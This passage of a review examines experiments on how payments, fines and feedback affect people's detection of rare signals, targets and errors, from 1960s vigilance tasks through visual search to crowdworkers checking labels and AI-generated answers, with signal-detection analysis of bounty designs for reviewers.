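The oldest of these pay experiments comes closest to a per-error bounty. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports fourteen experiments for the US Army on keeping monitors alert. National Guard trainees sat in soundproof booths facing a ring of 20 red lamps. The lamps lit in turn, four a second, so that a light seemed to jump round the ring. In the pay experiment, a lamp failed to light twelve times an hour, or once in every 1,200 turns, and the trainee had to press a button each time.

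Twenty trainees worked for pay and twenty worked without it. The paid trainees earned 20 cents for each failure they detected and lost 20 cents for each one they missed, so they could make at most $2.40 in the hour (roughly $25 today). Pressing the button when no lamp had failed cost them nothing, so someone who cared only about the money would have pressed all the time. The instructions were to press only when they saw a failure.

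In the first 20 minutes, the paid group detected significantly more failures than the unpaid group, but it did no better in the remaining 40. Each 20-minute period contained only four failures. Calculated from the published analysis of variance, the difference between the two groups' averages over the whole hour was about 0.15 failures per period.

The gain came early in the session, but if pay had kept attention from lapsing, it should have come late. Bergum and Lehr report only the share of failures detected, not false presses, so the paid trainees may have watched more closely early on, or they may have pressed whenever they had a vague impression that the light had skipped.

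Both groups then rested for 20 minutes and watched for another 90 minutes, with neither group paid. They did equally well for the first half hour. In the second and third half hours, the trainees who had lost their pay detected significantly fewer failures than those who had never been paid. Over the whole session, the gap was about half a failure in every six.

Bergum and Lehr concluded that withdrawing a reward leaves people less motivated than if they had never received one, and that careless use of rewards could reduce detection overall. Their data are also consistent with a less discouraging explanation. Trainees who had learned to press for money may have wanted more evidence before pressing once it earned nothing, in which case they would also have made fewer false presses. Neither explanation accounts very well for the half-hour delay before the gap appeared. With only forty trainees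 and a handful of signals, the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when a company ends a bounty programme, but the result is a good reason to measure performance after payments stop.

Two measures without bonuses improved detection more than bonuses did in the same series. Ten-minute breaks between half-hour watches kept detection almost constant. Trainees visited about four times during a watch by a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant missed about 36% as many signals as unsupervised trainees. However, the visitors pointed out missed signals, which also gave trainees a reason to press more readily, and again there are no figures for false presses.

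### Charging for false alarms as well

Another early experiment, reported in *The Effects of Values and Costs on the Detection and Identification*, varied the value of a hit and the cost of a miss or a false alarm. In it, 72 people listened for faint tones and had to say which tone they had heard. When the costs went up, people detected fewer tones. Their sensitivity didn't change with the costs or over time, but their criterion became stricter.

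The formula for β* predicts this if the costs of a miss and a false alarm rise together. Suppose a hit earns 10 cents and a miss or a false alarm costs 2 cents. The payoff part of the formula is then 2/(10 + 2), or 0.17. If both costs rise to 10 cents, it is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5, so people should require a likelihood ratio about three times as high before they respond. The larger stakes could also have made people listen harder, but d′ did not change, so there is no sign that they did.

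Raising the value of a hit had no effect, although the formula predicts that it should have made people respond more readily. People often give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size, which may be why only the costs had an effect. If this carries over to reviewing, changing the charge for wrong reports will affect how readily people report errors more than changing the bounty will.

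Williges, in *The role of payoffs and signal ratios in criterion changes*, found weaker effects. Forty-eight people watched a glowing panel for an hour and reported changes in its brightness. Payoffs and the proportion of signals varied between groups. The payoffs changed only the rate of false alarms, and only where signals were relatively common, while the proportion of signals affected both hits and false alarms. The groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of payoffs on hits. If hits really didn't change, the change in false alarms means that sensitivity changed. Williges concluded that the proportion of signals matters more than the payoffs. In review work, too, the rarity of errors may affect a reviewer's criterion more than the terms of the bounty do.

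### Many small losses or one large one

One weakness of a steady payment per signal is that the money still at stake shrinks as the session goes on. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, tested whether this causes performance to decline. Photographs of cities and mountains faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. Participants had to press a key for each city (90% of the pictures) and hold back for each mountain. Holding back for a mountain counted as a hit, and failing to press for a city counted as a false alarm.

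In one version, participants started with $18 and lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. To keep them from protecting their money by never pressing, the researchers also took 25 cents if they had failed to press for the city just before a mountain. With two of the ten minutes left, only about $3.60 was still at stake. In the other version, pay depended on a single mountain with a green outline, and anyone who pressed for it lost the whole $18. Participants believed it could appear at any time, but it always came after the ten minutes the researchers analysed, so the full $18 was at stake throughout those minutes.

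Both versions raised overall accuracy, with average d′ significantly higher than in an unpaid group from an earlier study by the same laboratory. In that earlier study, pay had also raised accuracy without slowing its decline. In a later experiment, 18 people did the task unpaid and then with the large loss, and their d′ rose from 2.87 to 3.76. Another group did the large-loss version twice and improved from 3.05 to 3.36, which suggests that practice accounts for about a third of the first group's gain.

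The two versions differed in how accuracy changed over the ten minutes:

| Participants | First task | Change in d′ per minute | Second task | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| 17 | One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 18 | Unpaid | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 |
| 18 | One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

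With small losses, sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.7 or 0.8 over ten minutes. When participants risked one large loss, it stayed level in all three groups that had already done the task once. Among newcomers, it fell steeply in one group and showed no significant decline in another.

Esterman and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that attention is a resource that runs out. They prefer an opportunity-cost account, in which people keep comparing the task with whatever else they could be thinking about and drift away once the task is no longer worth it. They also cite an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which performance fell over two hours and recovered when the experimenters offered an incentive, which shouldn't happen if the resource were exhausted. Still, ten minutes is a short test, and the steep decline in one group of newcomers shows that a constant stake isn't always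 enough to sustain performance.

Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that pay can raise measured sensitivity, because d′, which takes false alarms into account, went up. But the participants were probably attentive more of the time, and there is little reason to think they had become better at recognising mountains. A city and a mountain are easy to tell apart, and most failures in this task probably come from pressing out of habit while thinking of something else. Fewer of these lapses would produce the same rise in d′, as the last row of the first table shows.

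### Rewards for speed

Other experiments measure reaction times, which reveal lapses but don't separate sensitivity from criterion. In *Regulating Mind-Wandering and Sustained Attention with Goal-Setting, Feedback, and Incentives* (Robison, 2018), 111 students watched a stopwatch display and pressed a key as soon as the numbers started to run. Everyone's goal was to keep their average reaction time below 300 milliseconds over about half an hour. The reward for reaching it was $10 for one group and leaving half an hour early for another; a third group had no incentive.

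The incentives made no difference to performance. Reaction times averaged 367 milliseconds with the cash offer and 360 in both other groups, and all three groups slowed down as the task went on. The students who could earn $10 reported the lowest motivation, but only the difference between them and the early-release group was statistically significant.

The target was probably too hard. Robison had chosen 300 milliseconds because only about one person in ten had managed it in earlier research. Students saw their average after each block, so most would soon have known that they weren't going to win, and an all-or-nothing prize then gave them no reason to keep trying. A prize for finding every error in a document has the same flaw, because reviewers who think they have already missed one no longer expect to win.

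*Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention* (Garner, Shuman and Robison, 2024) reports two experiments in which one group was told that the length of the session would depend partly on how well they did, so every response could bring the end a little closer. Their reaction times still lengthened, but less steeply than in a control group, and their motivation and alertness held up better. Robison's students could also earn free time, but this didn't affect their speed, so the difference probably comes from letting people earn the reward gradually. The experiments measured performance by speed, so they don't show whether the incentive would also reduce false alarms.

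Rewards can also affect attention when they don't depend on how well people attend. In *Rewards Transiently and Automatically Enhance Sustained Attention*, Trach, deBettencourt and colleagues (2025) interrupted a monotonous colour-naming task every 20 seconds or so with an unrelated guessing game. A correct guess earned two stars on the screen. In two experiments with 161 people, attention to the main task improved for some seconds after a reward. In a third experiment with 135 people, attention improved in the same way when people did nothing to earn the rewards.

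Some of the benefit in pay experiments may therefore come from the brief excitement of winning. A reviewer on a bounty would mostly not feel this, because the money arrives only after an adjudicator accepts the report, which may take days.

### From pressing buttons to reading an argument

Reviewers' minds wander too, and a reviewer forty pages into a proof is in some ways like someone forty minutes into a monitoring task. A per-error bounty on a long document also resembles Esterman and colleagues' small losses, because the money still to be won shrinks as fewer pages remain to be searched. These experiments give some reason to expect that a bounty will make a reader more attentive overall, but that the last pages will still get less attention than the first.

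These experiments can't show whether a bounty makes people search for longer, because the display controls how long each signal can be seen. A lamp's failure to light lasts only a fraction of a second, whereas a reviewer can search an argument for errors for as long as they like.

The observers also knew exactly what they were looking for. Anyone watching can see that a lamp has failed, so a miss usually means that the observer wasn't paying attention or set too strict a criterion for reporting a failure. Reviewers also miss errors because they lack the knowledge to recognise them, which these experiments don't test.

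Pressing a button also takes less effort than writing a report, and monitoring tasks have no equivalent of a nitpick. A lamp either lights or fails to light, so observers paid for each failure have no trivial ones to report.

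## Experiments on pay in searches for rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues established this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with simulated baggage images. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers.

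Searchers can usually decide when to stop looking, unlike observers in long monitoring tasks, so search experiments can also show whether pay makes people look longer.

### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert explain the low-prevalence effect by two thresholds. One is the amount of evidence a searcher needs before calling an object a target, which corresponds to the criterion. The other is the quitting threshold, which determines when the searcher gives up. When targets are rare, people want more evidence and give up sooner. In *Reward delays quitting in visual search*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that people took an average of 1,205 milliseconds to decide correctly that a display held no target when 80% of displays had one, 1,088 when half did and 981 when 20% did.

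The usual formulas for d′ and c don't separate the two thresholds. Suppose a searcher who looks at every object has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 0. If the same person starts quitting after looking at 80% of the objects, hits fall to about 72% and false alarms to about 8%. The calculated c rises to 0.4 and d′ falls to 2.0, although the searcher judges each object as before. The early quitting can be detected only from the time spent on empty displays.

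Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40–60% of displays held a target with one in which 1–30% did, mostly 2–5%. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect for psychology. The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Early quitting alone should have lowered d′, so the pooled result suggests that most of the effect comes from people demanding more evidence before they report a target.

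The figure of 1.80 is probably too high. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. There is little doubt about the direction of the shift, however. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

According to the β* formula, people who want to be right as often as possible should become stricter when targets are rare. Where misses do far more harm than false alarms, extra pay for hits is one way to offset this strictness.

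### What searchers learn about their own mistakes

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was larger, by nearly one standard deviation, when people learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback follows displays with no target, so people learn that "no" is nearly always correct. Feedback summaries after each block of displays made no reliable difference, but all six estimates of their effect came from one publication.

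*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that feedback changed which kind of error people made. Cox had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 80% or 20% of displays. When targets were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner on empty displays. The 98 people without feedback made more false alarms when targets were rare, but their misses and search times did not change reliably. Cox suggests that people who rarely find anything, and are never told they were right, start to suspect that they are missing targets.

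When people sort items into categories without feedback, and examples of one category become rarer, they begin to include items in it that they would previously have left out. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious error might similarly start to count smaller faults as errors, which would produce nitpicks even without a bounty. This is speculation, because the experiments used simple images rather than documents.

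Reviewers in a bounty programme learn whether the adjudicator accepted each report, but usually hear nothing about the work they passed. Laboratory searchers become strict about reporting a target because they are repeatedly told they were right to report none. Bounty reviewers don't get that feedback, so the low-prevalence effect may be weaker for them than the pooled figure implies.

Wolfe and colleagues also tried other ways to help people catch more rare targets, such as slowing their responses or having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven changes they tried increased detection. That change was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, before returning to rare targets without feedback. People still expected frequent targets after each burst, so they reported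 targets more readily and false alarms rose as well. An organisation could create such bursts by planting errors.

Kunar and colleagues changed people's behaviour with false feedback alone. Sixty people without medical training searched mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their criterion was lower, and their d′ did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues gave people false feedback about both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both, but misses didn't fall and false alarms still rose.

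In a later experiment in the series, which used no deception, people missed fewer cancers when the instructions stressed the medical importance of the task. Anyone considering a bounty could try such instructions first, because they cost nothing.

### Paying for fast, correct answers

Kang and colleagues showed people six bars at a time and asked whether one of them was vertical. The colour of the display showed whether they could earn money on it. On a paying display, they won about 1.5 US cents if they answered correctly and faster than their own average during practice, and lost nothing if they answered wrongly. A correct "absent" earned as much as a correct "present", so the payment was a bonus for accuracy rather than a bounty for finding targets.

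When a reward was possible, people responded faster if a target was present (840 milliseconds against 883) and slower if it was absent (1,071 against 1,050). The table gives the other results. Half of the displays in the first experiment contained a target. The second experiment's figures are averages across conditions in which 20%, 50% and 80% of displays contained one. The d′ for the first experiment is calculated from the average error rates.

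| Experiment | Displays | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (65 people) | Unpaid | 18.1% | 2.9% | 2.8 | 0.51 |
| First (65 people) | Paid | 12.5% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.30 |
| Second (33 people) | Unpaid | 13.1% | 2.9% | 3.39 | 0.38 |
| Second (33 people) | Paid | 9.4% | 3.4% | 3.59 | 0.26 |

In the first experiment, people who were paid found more targets but also reported more that weren't there. They were no better at telling displays with a target from displays without one, so the payment only moved them along their ROC curve. In the second, d′, which measures that ability, rose slightly, and the increase in false alarms was not significant.

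Kang and colleagues think that people see finding the target as the real goal of a search, and that a reward makes them more reluctant to stop without finding it. This would explain why participants lingered on empty displays, even though lingering could cost them the bonus.

The move towards "yes" did, however, bring people closer to the best setting. When half of the displays hold a target and both correct answers earn the same, the best c is 0. Without pay, people were too strict, with a c of 0.51. With pay, their overall error rate fell from 10.6% to 8.7%. An accuracy bonus can therefore make people readier to report a target if they start out too cautious.

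The most encouraging results come from the condition in which 20% of displays held a target. With pay, misses fell from 22.7% to 16.0%, false alarms stayed about level (1.5% to 1.3%), and people spent 41 milliseconds longer on empty displays. Errors fell significantly more here than when targets were common. This is what search theory predicts when money makes people look for longer. But each person saw only 30 paid and 30 unpaid targets in this condition, and the analyses of d′ and c did not show that pay worked differently when targets were rare.

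### Paying more for rare targets

If rarity makes people too strict about reporting targets, a payer can try to offset this by raising the reward. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) tested this in *Homo economicus in visual search* by varying how often a target appeared in a cluttered scene and how much people gained by detecting it or lost by missing it. Detection fell as targets became rarer, and larger rewards restored it. A model that assumes people maximise expected reward accurately predicted detection rates in every condition, so the researchers suggested that employers could calculate what to pay for a desired detection rate.

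Kang and colleagues point out some limits of this experiment. Each display lasted only 50 milliseconds, so people could not search for longer. Searchers also gained points for both kinds of correct answer and lost points for both kinds of error, so the effects of the rewards and penalties are hard to separate. The rewards had no stable effect on detection in the first experiment but improved it in the second, where people competed for the highest payoff. A contest can make each point worth much more than its face value, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary payment per target would work as well.

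Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, used a task closer to reviewing because people had to look for several things at once. Each person memorised three household objects, such as a kettle, a helmet and a radio, then said whether any of the three was among eight objects on a screen. One of the three was present half of the time. The most common accounted for 70% of these appearances, the next for 20% and the rarest for 10%.

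In one experiment, finding the rarest object earned seven points and finding the most common earned one. In another, every object earned two. People earned points only if they answered correctly within a second, and the points got them tickets in a lottery for three £25 prizes. The researchers had chosen the unequal rewards to offset the objects' frequencies. The rarest object appeared in 10% of target displays and the most common in 70%, so both offered an average of 0.7 points per target display, and people who went by expected value alone would have found them equally well.

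People found the rarest object more slowly and missed it more often under both schemes, but the disadvantage was smaller when finding it earned seven points. Each experiment had 36 participants, but this comparison is between two separate groups, and Hadjipanayi and colleagues decided to make it after seeing the results. They analysed misses and response times but did not calculate d′ or c. The extra money may have drawn attention to the rare object, or it may have made people more willing to press "present" when they thought they had seen it.

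Many reviewers face a similar mixture of common trivial errors and rare serious ones. In this experiment, a reward seven times as large did not fully make up for a target that was seven times as rare. Reviewers may therefore look mainly for trivial errors even if the bounty for serious ones is raised in proportion to their rarity.

Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite two earlier studies, neither of them a direct test, as evidence that reward does little to offset the effect of rarity. In one, every display contained a target, and targets were worth more in some quarters of the screen than in others. People learned to look first where targets were frequent, but not where they were valuable. When value depended on colour instead, people found the valuable targets faster. The study therefore tested where people look first, not whether they overlook rare targets. In the other study, the researchers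 argued that finding any target is rewarding in itself. If so, common targets have an advantage that a bounty for rare ones must overcome.

Money may also not be the best reward for a tedious search. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people collected targets of different values from crowded displays. The more points they earned, the sooner the session ended. They preferred the most valuable targets, no matter how rare these were. They could stay on a display as long as they liked, so having no deadline may have helped as much as the chance to leave early.

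### Rewarding hits or fining misses

The β* formula uses only the sum of the reward for a hit and the penalty for a miss, so it shouldn't matter how a payer divides the money between them. In *The Impact of Performance Incentives During Training on Transfer of Learning*, Brennan, Madhavan and colleagues (2009) had people search X-ray images of luggage, 20% of which contained a weapon, for a bonus of up to $7. One group gained 350 points for a hit and lost 50 for a miss, while another gained 50 for a hit and lost 350 for a miss. Both groups lost 24 points for a false alarm and gained one for a correct rejection, so β* was 0.25 for both.

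The results below come from a second day, when the groups had to find kinds of weapon they had not seen in training. These results therefore reflect habits formed in training as well as any response to the points. d′ and c are calculated from the group averages.

| Points during training | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +350 for a hit, −50 for a miss | 61% | 60% | 0.0 | −0.3 |
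| +50 for a hit, −350 for a miss | 56% | 27% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One point gained or lost for any answer | 51% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| None | 48% | 23% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The group with the large reward for hits reported a weapon as often in harmless bags as in dangerous ones. The group with the large fine for misses found nearly as many weapons with less than half the false alarms. The common explanation that people weigh losses more heavily than gains fails here, because it predicts that the fined group would report weapons more readily than the rewarded group. Brennan and colleagues suggest that rewarding hits taught people to say "yes". Judging from the statistics, each group had only about sixteen people, and false alarm rates varied enormously within the groups, so a few people who reported a weapon in almost every bag may have had a large effect on the averages.

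A fifth group received no points and trained in the same way as the other group without points, except that it did not see pictures of the weapons beforehand. It did best, with 66% hits and 12% false alarms (a d′ of 1.6). Training therefore affected accuracy more than any of the point schemes did.

### Why people follow payoffs only partway

Both groups with large stakes reported less often than the points warranted. With a d′ of 0.7 and a β* of 0.25, a searcher maximizing points would have reported about 95% of harmless bags. Experiments outside visual search have found the same caution for decades. In Healy and Kubovy (1981), people saw plain numbers instead of faint signals and assigned each to one of two overlapping groups, but their cut-offs were still too close to neutral.

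In a 2002 review, Maddox gave two reasons. People want to be right as well as to earn money, so they compromise between the cut-off that earns the most and the one that leads to the fewest mistakes. They also learn slowly from their earnings, because a moderately wrong cut-off reduces those earnings only slightly.

The reviewer from the earlier calculation illustrates the second reason. That reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 and checks items of which one in ten contains an error, with a $10 bounty for each error found and a $2.50 charge for each false alarm. Over 1,000 items, the reviewer earns about $361 with the most profitable cut-off and $207 with the one that produces the fewest mistakes. The table shows what happens as the reviewer moves from the second cut-off towards the first.

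| Share of the way to the best cut-off | Earnings per 1,000 items | Errors caught (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $207 | 24 |
| Half | $311 | 40 |
| Three-quarters | $347 | 49 |
| All | $361 | 58 |

The reviewer would hardly notice the $14 they gain from the last quarter of the move, but they would find nine more errors for the payer by making it. So if the payer sets the charge by formula, reviewers will probably settle on a stricter standard than the formula predicts.

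Navalpakkam and colleagues dispute that people fail to follow payoffs. They argue that people maximise expected reward as they perceive it, and that earlier researchers ignored this perception. If 100 points feel only ten times as good as one point, for example, a searcher who gains 100 for a hit and loses one for a false alarm will act as if the ratio were 10 to 1. The payoff part of c depends on the logarithm of that ratio, so it will be half the size calculated from the actual points.

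This explanation probably accounts for part of the shortfall, but it can't explain why people also adjust too little to rarity when the payoffs are equal. In Kang and colleagues' second experiment, the average c was 0.56 when 20% of displays held a target and 0.09 when 80% did. Someone with the same d′ who wanted to be right as often as possible would have moved from 0.44 to −0.36, so the participants moved only about 60% as far as they should have for that goal. The best model in the 1998 chip-inspection study likewise had to include a criterion that shifts too little, even after allowing for how people value money.

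### Where the extra detections come from

Most of the extra detections in these experiments came from a looser criterion, meaning that people were readier to report a target. Navalpakkam and colleagues' participants saw each display for only 50 milliseconds and could not search for longer, so the rewards must have worked mainly by loosening the criterion, though some participants may also have paid closer attention. In Kang and colleagues' first experiment, the looser criterion accounts for the whole gain. In their second, finding as many targets through a looser criterion alone would have raised the false alarm rate to about 4.4%. The actual rate was 3.4%, so something else helped a little, most likely the extra time participants spent on empty displays.

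Targets are rarer in ordinary work than in the laboratory, so a looser criterion adds more false alarms for each additional target found. Suppose people checked 10,000 items, 1% of which contained a target, and pay had the same effect on misses and false alarms as in Kang and colleagues' first experiment. They would find about six more targets and raise about 190 more false alarms, or more than 30 for each additional target.

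However, these experiments probably understate how much pay can lengthen a search, because they discouraged or prevented long searches. Kang and colleagues paid people only for answers faster than their usual speed, Hadjipanayi and colleagues allowed one second, and Brennan and colleagues showed each bag for three seconds. A reviewer with a long document and no deadline can respond to a bounty by reading for another hour.

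## Experiments on pay for checking labels, AI answers and code

People who check labels, chatbot answers or code can usually take as long as they like, unlike participants in the timed laboratory searches. Most experiments on this work use crowdworkers, who are paid small sums for small tasks on sites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Paying crowdworkers more doesn't by itself make them more accurate. In 2009, Mason and Watts found that people who earned more per task completed more tasks but did them no better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, cites a later experiment with a similar result.

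Tying pay to answer quality has worked better, though not reliably. In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 financial, social and mixed schemes. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), people in the control group gave 2.08 correct answers on average, and the two best schemes each added almost half an answer. One penalised people for disagreeing with other workers. Under the other, the "Bayesian truth serum", people predict how others will answer and are rewarded for answers that prove more common than predicted. Purely social incentives had no measurable effect. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for good work raised quality on some tasks, and that the exact standard required for a bonus made little difference.

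### Paying for every find

Mao and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which crowdworkers looked for planets around distant stars and one group earned money for each find. Each graph showed one star's brightness over about 35 days, and workers drew a box around any dip that might come from a planet passing in front of the star. Of the 1,000 graphs, 250 contained simulated dips, up to six each, and the other 750 contained no dips from planets as far as the researchers knew. Like errors in a long document, the dips were easy to miss or confuse with harmless irregularities, and workers didn't know how many there were.

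One group earned about two cents per box, right or wrong, for up to eight boxes per graph. Another earned 3.3 cents per graph, and a third earned eight cents per minute. Volunteers had already searched the same graphs without pay. In the table, precision and the share of dips found are for graphs with simulated dips, and the cost is calculated from the hourly earnings.

| Pay | Boxes per graph | Seconds per graph | Precision | Dips found | Cost per graph |
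|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per box | 1.90 | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 3.7 cents |
| Per graph | 1.38 | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 3.3 cents |
| Per minute | 1.35 | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 4.6 cents |
| None (volunteers) | 1.25 | not comparable | 65.6% | 51.8% | none |

Workers paid per box drew 40% more boxes than workers paid by the minute, but did not find more dips. Their precision was significantly lower at every difficulty level except the hardest.

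The precision figures leave out the graphs without dips, so they understate the problem of false alarms with pay per box. Dividing the share of dips found by precision gives the number of boxes drawn per real dip, which was 0.76 with pay per box and 0.70 with pay per minute. No graph had more than six dips, so on graphs with dips, people paid per box drew at most 0.4 more boxes per graph than people paid per minute. Only a quarter of the graphs had dips, so those graphs account for at most 0.1 of the overall difference of 0.55 boxes per graph. At least four-fifths of the extra boxes were therefore on graphs with no known dip, where every box was a false alarm. Across all the graphs, the share of boxes that marked a real dip was about 30% lower with pay per box than with pay per minute.

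Compared with pay per minute, pay per box made people report more readily and made them worse at telling dips from noise, since they drew more boxes but found slightly fewer dips. They were probably less accurate because they spent almost seven seconds less on each graph. Pay per graph encouraged people to hurry even more, and on the hardest graphs, workers paid that way found significantly fewer dips than workers paid per box.

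Pay per box also cost about 17% less per dip found than pay per minute. That could be a good bargain if checking the boxes is cheap, since the savings would pay for more searching. But if an astronomer needs ten minutes to check each box, the extra false alarms cost far more than the payer saves.

None of the groups took full advantage of the pay scheme. A worker interested only in the money would have drawn eight boxes on every graph, but the average was under two. Many workers said they stopped early because they were unsure of the quality of their work. On Mechanical Turk, a client can refuse to pay for poor work, and refusals lower the worker's approval rating, which many clients check before offering a task. The fear of refusal discourages false alarms as a fine would, even though Mao and colleagues didn't impose one.

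In a pilot experiment, workers earned 4.5 cents per box and averaged 1.96 boxes per graph. Cutting the rate by more than half lowered the average only to 1.90. This fits the theory, in which the size of a bounty hardly affects the criterion when reports take little effort and wrong ones carry no penalty.

An ordinary per-error bounty should encourage fewer wrong reports than this scheme did, because a wrong report would earn nothing and waste a few seconds. But it would probably still encourage many if there were no charge for false alarms.

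### Bonuses for being right

Three experiments offered reviewers an accuracy bonus. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had 307 crowdworkers judge from 100 photographs of building entrances whether a wheelchair user could enter without meeting a barrier. Half of the entrances were barrier-free.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment on a task closer to grading. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate, and they could search the web. Some worked without AI help, while others saw evidence found by an AI fact-checker, with or without its reasoning and verdict. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

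*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the three experiments, with 2,784 people. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored the last seven of ten tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

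| Task | Bonus | Condition | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrances | £3 | 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers right | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot sentences, unaided | An hour's pay | 80% right over at least six answers | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Chatbot sentences, with evidence | An hour's pay | 80% right over at least six answers | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Emissions figures | £0.75 | Accuracy in the top 10% | about 67% | no meaningful difference |

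The bonus made people slightly more accurate, but only in the first experiment. Within groups, the difference was significant only for people who had clear rules for what counts as barrier-free. In a model that also accounted for how difficult people found the task and how helpful they found the instructions, the gain shrank to one percentage point and was no longer significant.

This small gain was also expensive. Someone who labels 80% of the photographs correctly has about a two-thirds chance of getting at least eight of ten right, so the bonus would cost about £2 per person on average. That buys about two more correct labels out of 100, at roughly £1 each, whereas the base pay of £4.50 works out at less than five pence a label.

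It's also unclear whether the bonus raised sensitivity. Laux and colleagues report only the share of correct labels, so we can't compare hits with false alarms. People took longer over each photograph, so they may have looked more carefully. But if they had started out too strict or too lenient, moving towards a neutral criterion would also have made them more accurate, as it did in Kang and colleagues' first search experiment.

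### More time without more accuracy

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the bonus made raters slower, whatever help they had. Accuracy didn't improve significantly, so the extra time seems to have achieved little. This matters because, in theory, pay could raise sensitivity mainly by making reviewers search longer.

One hint that the extra effort helped comes from sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged wrongly. Jain and colleagues found that unaided raters were right about 67.1% of these with a bonus and 61.4% without one. People also found these sentences harder, so the bonus may have helped most where there was most to gain from checking. But the result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and was one of many comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Calculations from the overall figures suggest that on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, accuracy was slightly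 lower with a bonus (about 70%) than without one (71.3%).

We can't calculate d′ or c from this split. Both groups of sentences contain true and false ones, so a correct answer may be a hit or a correct rejection. A rater who became more suspicious of everything would catch more of the false sentences the fact-checker had approved, without getting better at telling true sentences from false ones.

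The bonus also didn't make raters more sceptical of bad advice. When the fact-checker's verdict was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters, even when both groups could earn a bonus. But in earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, larger rewards had made people less likely to follow an AI's mistakes. A payer who gives reviewers an AI assistant therefore can't count on a bonus to keep them checking its verdicts.

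These results may be weak partly because the bonuses were hard to win. A rater who is right 68% of the time has about a 38% chance of getting at least five of six answers right. Over 14 answers, roughly an hour's work, the chance of reaching 80% is about one in eight. Careful work could improve these odds, but most raters would still expect to miss the bonus.

The prize in Beck and colleagues' experiment was worse in this respect, because only one person in ten could win it. It was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, on top of a fixed £1.95. Beck and colleagues mention the small prize, the long odds and the difficulty of the task as possible reasons the prize failed.

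By contrast, someone with 78% accuracy in the entrance experiment had about a 62% chance of winning, and each percentage point of accuracy above that raised the chance by about three points. This may be why the £3 bonus had some effect, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The explanation fits Robison's stopwatch experiment, in which a prize that few people could win made nobody faster.

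### When reporting an error takes extra work

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to report an error. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to enter the correct one. This extra step made people miss more of the wrong figures but wrongly reject fewer of the correct ones.

The bonus slightly increased both right and wrong corrections, but Beck and colleagues considered the increase too small to matter. So having to find and type a number affected people's willingness to report more than the chance of winning 75 pence did. This fits the idea that the effort of writing a report slightly discourages every report.

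The extra step's effect on accuracy is less clear. In a simple comparison, accuracy was 68% for people who had to enter a figure and 66% for those who didn't, a significant difference (p = 0.028). Accuracy didn't differ in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. Because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, accuracy can stay level only if the rate of wrong corrections falls by a third more than the rate of right ones. People may therefore have dropped their weakest suspicions first, perhaps because they couldn't find a better figure in the table.

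Time spent had the opposite pattern in the same regression. People who took longer over the whole task caught more wrong figures and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct ones. They chose their own pace, so the extra time may not have caused these differences. But the differences are what one would expect if longer reading turns up both real errors and correct work that looks suspicious.

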